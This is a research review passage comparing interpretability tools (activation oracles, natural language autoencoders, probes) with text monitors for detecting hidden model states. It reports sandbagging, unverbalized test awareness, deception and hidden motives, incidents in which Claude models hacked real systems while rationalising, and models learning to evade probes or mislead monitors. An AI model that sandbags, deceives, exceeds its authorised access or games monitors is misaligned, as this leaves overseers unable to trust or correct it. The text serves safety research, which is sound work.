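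How well an oracle works depends heavily on how the investigator phrases the question. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the options reversed, because a language model may favour whichever option it read last. They compared the oracle's scores for the two words in each order and averaged the results.

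Open questions are harder. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of published oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The answers also give no indication of how reliable they are, and when an oracle is asked for a confidence level, the level it states is almost unrelated to whether the answer is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simpler recipe and found that rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, made up a story about users choosing memorable brand names.

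An oracle can also miss a concept that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that have had further training. It distinguishes whether the concept is present in the activation from whether the oracle can put it into words. An oracle's "no" is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't representing the concept.

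Text inversion may be a worse problem for a backup monitor. Activations carry a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that. Its answers may be correct, but it would then miss much the same misconduct as a text monitor. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes attempts to reduce this and other problems by using activations from several layers and tokens, inserting them more strongly, and training on better conversations and on text that the model itself wrote. The paper predicts that these changes will help only partially.

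### How a natural language autoencoder works

An oracle can also use the question to construct a plausible answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, do not take a question. Each NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activation.

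Training minimises the average squared error:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild it. The two models learn in different ways:

1. The reconstructor learns from examples. Its input is the description, its target is the original activation, and each training step moves its output closer to the target.
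2. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because the error can't pass back through its choice of words. In the open-model versions, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns a higher reward the smaller the error it leads to. If one leaves an error of 0.2 and another 0.6, training makes the first more likely.

The researchers report the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructions explain, calculated as 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where L is the NLA's reconstruction error and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their error was 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average.

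The objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The two models could score well by using a private code, and something like this happened in early experiments, when some runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on readable summaries, which brings the score to about 0.3–0.4, and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from its starting behaviour.

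Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those summaries. It was instructed to read a text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. The verbalizer is therefore first trained on one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

To test for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. The researchers still think that enough training would probably produce a code eventually.

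### True themes and invented details

The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and used five tests to check whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold. Results improved during training on all five tests for all three models, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The tests show that NLAs extract real information, but not that they extract anything a text monitor would miss, because a language model that read the original text would probably have done well on all of them.

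The descriptions also contain many false details, and training did not make these less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and don't rely on single statements.

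The training objective may explain why some false details persist. Deleting a false claim that was related to the passage worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, is still useful to the reconstructor because it indicates that the activation has to do with Korean history. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction most, but the differences were too noisy to be used to test individual claims.

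These results cover only claims about the passage. How often an NLA's claims about what the model was thinking are false is unknown.

### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

NLAs were useful in the audit of Opus 4.6 mainly because they gave researchers ideas to test. An early version of the model sometimes replied to English messages in other languages. In one case, a user wrote late at night about drinking vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They later found such examples, which is strong corroboration because the training data is independent of the NLA.

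In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA output suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

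The most important finding for monitoring was unverbalized evaluation awareness. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this more widely, the researchers used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model judged that any description referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

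By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those the model never wrote down a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% on ordinary conversations with users. It was 4% on internal coding sessions, but that was only two of 50 sessions, both about designing tests.

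The researchers could not check the model's beliefs directly, so they changed things that ought to affect its suspicion. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measured rate on all six sets of tests, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven sets, though some differences were small enough to be noise. Gurnee and colleagues later compared the NLA with a score based on how strongly the Jacobian lens picked up "fictional" and "simulation". This score distinguished positions the NLA had flagged from other positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

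These results make it likely that the NLA was detecting something related to being tested, but they are weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested. Steering adds a "test" direction to the activations that the verbalizer reads, so an NLA that merely recognised this direction would also have passed. Both tools might also respond to a transcript that looks like a test even if the model hasn't concluded that it is one.

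The rates depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, so they don't estimate how often the model suspected a test. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing would have at least one false flag among 50 sampled tokens. Sampling can also miss real suspicion. On the blackmail test as a whole, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected suspicion, so a text monitor would have done better there. The NLA's descriptions often didn't mention suspicion even for tokens next to where the model had written it.

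### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor investigate a whole model. The target was the model organism with the secret about reward models. An AI agent could talk to the target and use various tools to find the motive behind its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits but not for the shared motive.

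Most attempts still failed. If attempts succeeded independently, ten attempts with an NLA would include at least one success 72–80% of the time, compared with at most about 26% without one. A developer would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor might lack, because earlier work had already located features for the hidden motive at the layer they used, just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the biases but never mentioned reward models. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained documents about the biases, they did well by searching alone, and the NLA did not improve their results.

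### Choosing between the three

NLAs need far more computation than the other two methods. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and rule out describing every token while a model is in training.

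| | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A ranked list of single tokens | An answer to a chosen question | A description of several short passages |
| Preparation | Averaging derivatives over 10 to 1,000 short texts | Training one model, for 10 to 90 processor-hours in the published cases | Training two models, for 576 processor-hours or more on a 27-billion-parameter model |
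| Computation per reading | One matrix multiplication and the unembedding step | One prompt and a short answer | About 500 generated tokens |
| Main weaknesses | Misses concepts without a one-token name, and how concepts relate | Depends on wording, and may answer from reconstructed text | Invents details, and may miss what a different layer would reveal |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with NLAs. An AI agent used one tool or the other to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been thinking in six transcripts. The lens did about as well as NLAs on four transcripts and much worse on the other two. On the unexpected Russian reply, it scored 6.0 out of 10 against 9.9 for NLAs, and it showed no Russian words before "vodka". However, the correct answers came from the earlier NLA study, so the comparison favours NLAs.

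An auditor could also combine the lens with an NLA. The lens takes little enough computation to run on every token of a transcript, and its readings could help the auditor choose where to run the NLA instead of sampling tokens at random. This would work only if the lens picked up some sign of the problem. In the Russian case, the lens would have directed the auditor to the tokens after "vodka", and the auditor would have missed the earlier tokens that led the researchers to the faulty training data.

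## Whether internal tools catch what reading the text misses

Much of what internal tools extract from a model's activations is also in the transcript, where a text monitor can find it more easily. To show that a tool could serve as a fallback, researchers have to compare it with a good text monitor on the same cases. The few studies that have done this report mixed results, and several had designs that favoured one of the two methods.

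### Probes that only matched the text

The security study by Li and colleagues found no clear difference between activation probes and text classifiers. DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, examined 200 pieces of code and had to decide whether each contained a vulnerability, what kind it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. The researchers fed each prompt and the model's reasoning back through the model and averaged the activations over the first 256 reasoning tokens. They then trained probes on these averages to tell whether the reasoning identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed exploitability. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, but text classifiers given the same stretch of reasoning did about as well as the probes, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences all included zero.

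The probes had little chance of outperforming the text classifiers, because fixed rules had assigned the labels by checking the text of the reasoning, so everything the probes had to find was already in writing. The tie therefore leaves open whether the activations held anything extra, but it shows that a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 may be doing nothing that a simple text classifier couldn't do. The probes also had no greater advantage over text classifiers on the model's own reasoning than on analyses written by a different model, so they were probably detecting what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its conclusions.

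Li and colleagues also replaced the activations' component along the "identifies a vulnerability" direction with its average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The model probably uses that direction, which a text classifier couldn't have revealed. But this doesn't mean that a monitor using the probe would catch more than a text classifier.

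### Answers the model reaches before the text does

Activations can be ahead of the text. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions at successive points in its reasoning. They compared three methods:

- An attention probe predicts the answer from the activations so far.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the model choose immediately.
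- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and reports which answer the model has settled on, if any.

The researchers tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

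Boppana and colleagues measured the gap by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 80% to 95% while the monitor's rose from 20% to 95%, the difference would be about 0.6. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model worked it out. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227.

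This is good evidence that a model can settle on an answer and keep writing as if it were undecided. It is weaker evidence for reading activations, because forced answering did roughly as well and needs only the ability to interrupt the model and make it answer. The comparison was also unfair to the monitor, because its instructions let it reply that the model hadn't settled yet, which discouraged it from solving the question itself. A monitor that solved an easy factual question would often have predicted the model's answer before the model wrote anything.

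The monitor could also identify the answer by the end of the reasoning, so the probe's advantage was that it did so earlier. That could be valuable with an agent if it let an operator intervene before the agent acted. But this probe only had to choose between four options, and an operator looking for sabotage wouldn't have a short list of possible plans to choose from. Ordinary linear probes performed near chance even on this task.

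Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could generally predict the answer earlier in larger models, so the text may fall further behind the probes on easy questions as models improve. But the text does seem to reflect real uncertainty where the model backtracked or had a sudden realisation, since these moments appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large change of belief.

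### Nine tasks chosen because reading fails

Existing tests of text monitors are often too easy to show whether another method adds anything. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues therefore built nine tasks on which GPT-5.2 struggles when it reads the chain of thought (*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*).

Three tasks are to predict whether a model will soon stop reasoning, whether it will use a command to delete itself after repeated failures, and how confident it will say it is. Two are to determine whether a user's opinion or a professor's hint influenced the answer. Two more are to judge whether an answer or a trace's length is unusual for that model on that question. The last two are to estimate how undecided a model is partway through its reasoning, and to choose which sentences to keep in a shortened version.

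The researchers got most of their labels by running the model many times. For example, they counted Qwen3-32B as about to stop reasoning only if it stopped 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of 50 continuations. They tested each method on data from the same kind of source as its training examples and on unfamiliar data. They scored most tasks with OpenAI's g-mean², on which guessing gets 0.25.

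They compared GPT-5.2 with several kinds of probe and with TF-IDF, an old method that counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. TF-IDF doesn't use activations, so when it does as well as a probe, the text contains a signal that GPT-5.2 failed to use.

That seems to have happened when the task was to predict the end of the reasoning. On unfamiliar data, every probe had an AUROC above 0.90 and GPT-5.2 did worse than chance, but TF-IDF also did far better than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did badly because it predicted that the reasoning would end soon in at least 93% of cases, when the true figure was 50%. On the self-deletion task, too, the probes and GPT-5.2 had similar AUROCs, so the probes' lead came mostly from badly chosen thresholds.

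The professor's hint gave a better result for internal access:

| Method | Score on familiar data | Score on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, given only a description of the task | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| TF-IDF | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Both text methods lost much of their accuracy on a new subject, but the probe stayed accurate, as a fallback should. However, the unfamiliar data came from only 20 questions, and the result did not extend to the similar task about a user's opinion. On that task, a linear probe scored 0.809 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.825 on familiar data, and both fell to about chance on unfamiliar data. When the task was to predict how confident the model would say it was, the probes scored below chance on unfamiliar data. GPT-5.2 recognised unusually long or short traces better than most of the other methods, probably because it could estimate how much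 reasoning a question needed.

The probes or TF-IDF beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. Ivanova and colleagues don't conclude that these methods are better, because the methods had far more examples to learn from. To predict the end of the reasoning, for instance, they were trained on 46,160 examples, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful at most.

The choice of tasks also put GPT-5.2 at an unfair disadvantage. In an early version of the professor task, the hint could be wrong, and text monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, largely by checking whether the answer was correct. The researchers then made every hint correct so that this check would no longer work. They acknowledge that most of the tasks are unlike real deployment, mainly because text monitors already do well on realistic ones. The testbed therefore measures how internal tools perform on tasks where reading the text works poorly,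 without measuring how common such tasks are.

Other hint experiments suggest that this depends heavily on the kind of influence. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and answers of 12 open-weight models for words related to the hints they had followed. Such words were missing from both in only 2.4% of cases when the hint was a professor's opinion, but in about 38% when it was a visual pattern. A text monitor could notice such a word, though its presence doesn't prove that the model admitted the influence.

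A paper on the testbed, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, also reports results for human reviewers and for an AI agent with interpretability tools. The human reviewers and text monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. Trained classifiers, the agent and text monitors each did best on some tasks.

The paper also combined all the methods, using familiar data to choose how to combine them and unfamiliar data to score the result. The combination beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. This would be encouraging if the methods made different mistakes and so could cover for each other, but a combination can also win by relying on the best method for each task. Because this one included text monitors, the result doesn't show how much the activations contributed.

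### Readings in words that did not improve predictions

Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders have all helped auditors find flaws that researchers had trained into models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools also help explain behaviour that nobody deliberately trained in.

An AI investigator first looked for odd behaviour in models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts. It then edited each prompt to find out what caused the behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function call randomNum(10, 2). In 26 of 30 replies, it said the function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returned numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the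 original names had misled the model.

A second agent (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments) then read the original transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by 15 points or less. Some agents could also use one of the three tools up to five times.

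None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. It still held after the researchers had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings.

The agents made some use of the tools. On the random-number example, the NLA described a number "between min and max", which helped the agent suspect the parameter names. But other readings missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript usually showed anyway, but it almost never connected the two. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6%.

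This is the most direct evidence that internal readings can add nothing for someone who already has the transcript. The result is more credible because most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its own audits. But the study didn't test monitoring for misconduct. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and a model may represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly. The agents also weren't allowed to steer the model, because steering would have let them approximate the experiment whose result they had to predict. That rule was necessary, but it excluded some of the most informative uses of internal access.

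In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what the result means for system cards, where Anthropic usually applies these tools to questions about what a model believed. This test didn't measure belief, but claims about belief often imply a prediction. If a reading suggests that a model thought its workaround was legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. The researchers recommend checking such claims by experiment, for instance by changing the prompt. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

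### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Detecting problems is harder for both text and internal monitors when someone has trained a model to defeat them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK's AISI in December 2025, used an auditing game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A red team fine-tuned five models for a blue team to investigate. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless. The red team could also give any of the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

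In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes trained to detect deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct. The team missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate an actual weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the harmless models' habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team couldn't tell which detections to trust. The team lost even though internal access had given it a real signal that the text lacked.

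The game put text monitors at a disadvantage because the red team had trained the underperformance directly into the models, so they didn't need to plan it in a chain of thought that a monitor could read. Taylor and colleagues chose this setup to represent future models that can sandbag without written reasoning, and they say it is probably too pessimistic about current ones. With so few models and only one blue team, they could not estimate how often each method would succeed.

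The most effective method was further training, which relied on neither text nor activations. In the second phase, the blue team could train the models on up to 16 correct answers to a test, and a single one was enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was less useful for identifying the sandbaggers, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. But a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do may not need to identify sandbagging if training can remove it. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that underperform for reasons of their own may be harder to fix with training.

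After the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, sparse autoencoders and probes trained specifically on sandbagging looked promising. That is weak evidence that they would have helped the blue team, because a signal is much easier to find when you know where it should be.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of internal access revealing something that reading the text missed. When researchers steered the model away from suspecting a test, its misbehaviour rose from none of 100 scenarios to roughly 8% under some settings. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase, since zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

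An auditor limited to text could have made the scenarios more realistic, but could not have directly removed the suspicion while keeping the scenario the same. This advantage applies only to audits, because a live monitor has to judge what a model is actually doing, and steering the model changes what it does.

### What internals added to Anthropic's incident investigations

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly called the internet a simulation,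 and Anthropic wanted to know whether it believed this.

Anthropic examined 234 actions for which the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA output indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. The template lens also detected signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences that called the environment simulated, at 11.6% of token positions compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers both results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence of hidden doubt.

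That caution seems right, because the systems were real and the model had just read their output. If an NLA wrote "the network is real", it might have been summarising that output rather than revealing a belief. Anthropic reports a control for the lens but not for the 19% figure, so it is unclear how often the NLA would produce such text for a model that had no doubts.

Experiments that used only text gave stronger evidence. Anthropic showed the outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions had included a clear statement that the systems were real. Anthropic also replayed the point just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about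 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the plan about as often as before. A more explicit statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. These experiments therefore revealed the model's biased reading of the evidence, Anthropic's main concern, without access to activations.

The investigation of a second model, an internal research model, had a better comparison group. When asked whether it would attack a target it knew to be real, this model often said no and then found a reason to continue. NLAs showed a stable sign of rationalisation in only 10 of 210 such answers (under 5%), and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But if the comparison group was just the 15 other answers in which the model had said no, the same rate would produce fewer than one sign on average,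 so finding none would be weak evidence of a difference. An NLA's output may also include "building a justification" simply because the model is writing one.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled Anthropic's offline text monitor. In a test on the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to classify them as having no real stakes. It flagged about 50% when given only the messages, actions and results, without the reasoning. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused, and it flagged nothing without the reasoning. Running the same text monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents. Any internal monitor should have to outperform that inexpensive method.

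Anthropic also scored the models' actions with the probe classifiers it uses to block cyberattacks by users. The probes flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three incidents it tested. But many of these turns came before the models reached the internet, when they were still doing the exercise as intended. The probes could recognise hacking, but the important question in these incidents was whether the hacking was authorised.

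## Whether an internal reading can be trusted, and whether it survives training

Deception detectors are also hard to test because there are few confirmed examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Smith and colleagues say the examples are scarce because confirming one requires knowing what the model believed and wanted. An observer can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. Observers can safely guess that an animal is driven by hunger or fear, but they are uncertain about both the beliefs and the desires of a language model, and in a plain conversation its only actions are more words.

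### Cases that only look like deception

Many test cases for deception detectors come from fictional scenarios. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark researchers have used to evaluate these detectors, the model is a secret service agent with a reason to hide a possible breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts probably had, it very often answered "AI safety researcher", an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real users. Gemini may have been writing fiction without intending to deceive anyone.

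A prompt can also change what a model believes. After one prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, Gemini kept saying so and was very hard to talk out of it. But after the MASK prompts, an instruction to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest statement, and a test that labelled it a lie would count a detector's correct answer as an error.

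Mislabelled cases can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a test contains 100 cases labelled as lies, but 80 are role-play and 20 are real deception. A detector that catches 95% of the role-play but only 20% of the deception would score 80%.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways to avoid the problem. One is to label known falsehoods instead of deception, as FAR.AI did for its large dataset. Falsehoods are easier to collect, but researchers still have to separate lies from mistakes and fiction. Another is to take the labels from the chain of thought, but this would label as honest all deception that the chain of thought doesn't reveal.

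A third approach is to train a model to lie. Such training affects a model's behavior more than its beliefs, so the lying may be a reflex rather than deliberate deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that detectors trained on simple lies could also work on strategic ones, but they point out that nobody can test this without examples of strategic deception. They are more optimistic about studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

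### Scoring written reasoning has the same problem

Researchers have no record of a model's true reasoning, so they also have to measure the faithfulness of a chain of thought indirectly. *CASE* (2026) describes two common tests. The filler-token test replaces the chain of thought with dots and counts how often the answer changes. Early answering cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and checks whether the model already gives its final answer.

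Both tests measure how much the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is accurate. The models that diagnosed thyroid cases needed their written reasoning, but that reasoning left out the influence of the patient's sex. Conversely, a model could finish a calculation within a single pass and then describe it correctly, and both tests would count that description as unfaithful.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses a stricter test, which changes an intermediate result and checks whether the model's decision changes to match. Suppose a model fills in a checklist, and a fixed rule determines which decision follows from it. Even if the model's decision matches the checklist, the model may have ignored the checklist and taken a shortcut. Changing the checklist helps reveal whether the decision depends on it. The same logic applies to activations.

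### What each check on a reading proves

Finding the same concepts in two places doesn't show that they do anything. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looks for concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing. It then removes the shared concepts from the direct run and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

Δp = p(answer, activations intact) − p(answer, shared concepts removed)

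If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, Δp is 0.5, which is good evidence that those concepts support the answer. A value near zero is harder to interpret, because the written reasoning may be a rationalisation, or the model may hold the same information in other features that the researchers left in place.

An intervention like this shows that a direction in the activations affects the output, but not that researchers have labeled the direction correctly. A "deception" direction might instead represent fiction or a hostile tone. Researchers also need to compare the result with removing random directions of similar size, since that alone can change some answers.

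Agreement between tools helps only as far as the tools make different mistakes. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and each of two tools flags 70% of models that have one and 10% of models that don't. One flag raises the probability to about 44%. A second flag raises it to about 84% if the tools' errors are independent, but leaves it at 44% if the second tool always gives the same result as the first. With two tools that read the same activations, the probability will usually be somewhere in between. Evidence from outside the activations, such as the faulty training examples that explained Claude's Russian replies, is therefore more useful than a second internal reading. Taylor lists the overlap between monitoring methods among the subjects most in need of research.

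Predicting a model's behaviour is a more demanding check. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do. By that standard, the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested added nothing to a reading of the transcript. The test was to predict the results of experiments that anyone with access to the model could have run. It stood in for questions that nobody can check, such as whether a model's unwritten suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the checkable questions is a reason to doubt the tools on the others.

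One defence of internal tools is that they are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders (NLAs) had suggested the cause of odd behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have saved the original researchers time, but these cases don't show that it found anything they would otherwise have missed.

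### Blind tests on planted flaws

In blind tests, such as the sandbagging game, investigators don't know the answer in advance, so they can't pick out the readings that fit it. *AuditBench* (2026), which introduces a collection of model organisms for such tests, cites an earlier audit in which three of four teams found the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit biases in reward models. This result is evidence that an audit can succeed, but it is weaker evidence for internal tools because the teams could also use other methods.

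Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to read from a model's activations. Narrow training on one flaw tends to leave concepts unrelated to the prompt in the activations. These give an auditor an obvious lead, as when the Jacobian lens showed "reward" on an arithmetic question. When Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted, the cause was usually some feature of the prompt, so it did not stand out in the activations. They think this difference explains why the same tools did well in auditing games and failed in their test.

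In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily the quirk can be found. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to find the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

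The results varied widely between training methods, and the method that made a quirk easiest to find differed between quirks, tools and sometimes base models. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16.3% when the researchers transferred a quirk by training a different base model on the first model's answers. It was 10.8% when they built the quirk into the data for one stage of a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones, but a tool's success on one kind of model organism does not reliably predict its success on another.

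A tool's failure to find a flaw can be just as hard to interpret. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from AuditBench. To pass, a model had to show its documented flaw on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, it may have missed the flaw, or the model may barely have it.

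Blind tests are also hard to repeat because, as Taylor and colleagues note, a team that has seen the answers is no longer blind.

Taylor thinks flaws are much harder to catch when the model isn't aware of them. Taylor's examples include isolated backdoors and the hardest of the institute's sandbagging models. Hidden goals that a model is aware of can usually be found. This makes sense if most tools work by detecting a concept the model is using, such as "I am hiding this". A model that has merely learned to give wrong answers to certain questions may have no such concept active.

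Smith and colleagues leave reflexes like this out of their definition of strategic deception, on the grounds that developers can often measure and correct them by ordinary means. A perfect detector of strategic deception could therefore miss them all. Asking the model about its own behaviour may not help either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data, so there was no sign that either had special access to its own workings.

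### Why rewarding a clean reading can backfire

Everything so far assumes that nobody has trained the model on the reading. If a probe can detect lying, a developer might want to penalise the model whenever the probe fires. The model can then improve its score either by no longer lying or by lying in a way that the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the lying continues and the developer can no longer detect it. Similarly, in a small Google experiment, a model came to mention its hacks less often while signs of hacking increased.

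A clean reading from that probe would then tell an auditor nothing, because honest and deceptive models would both pass.

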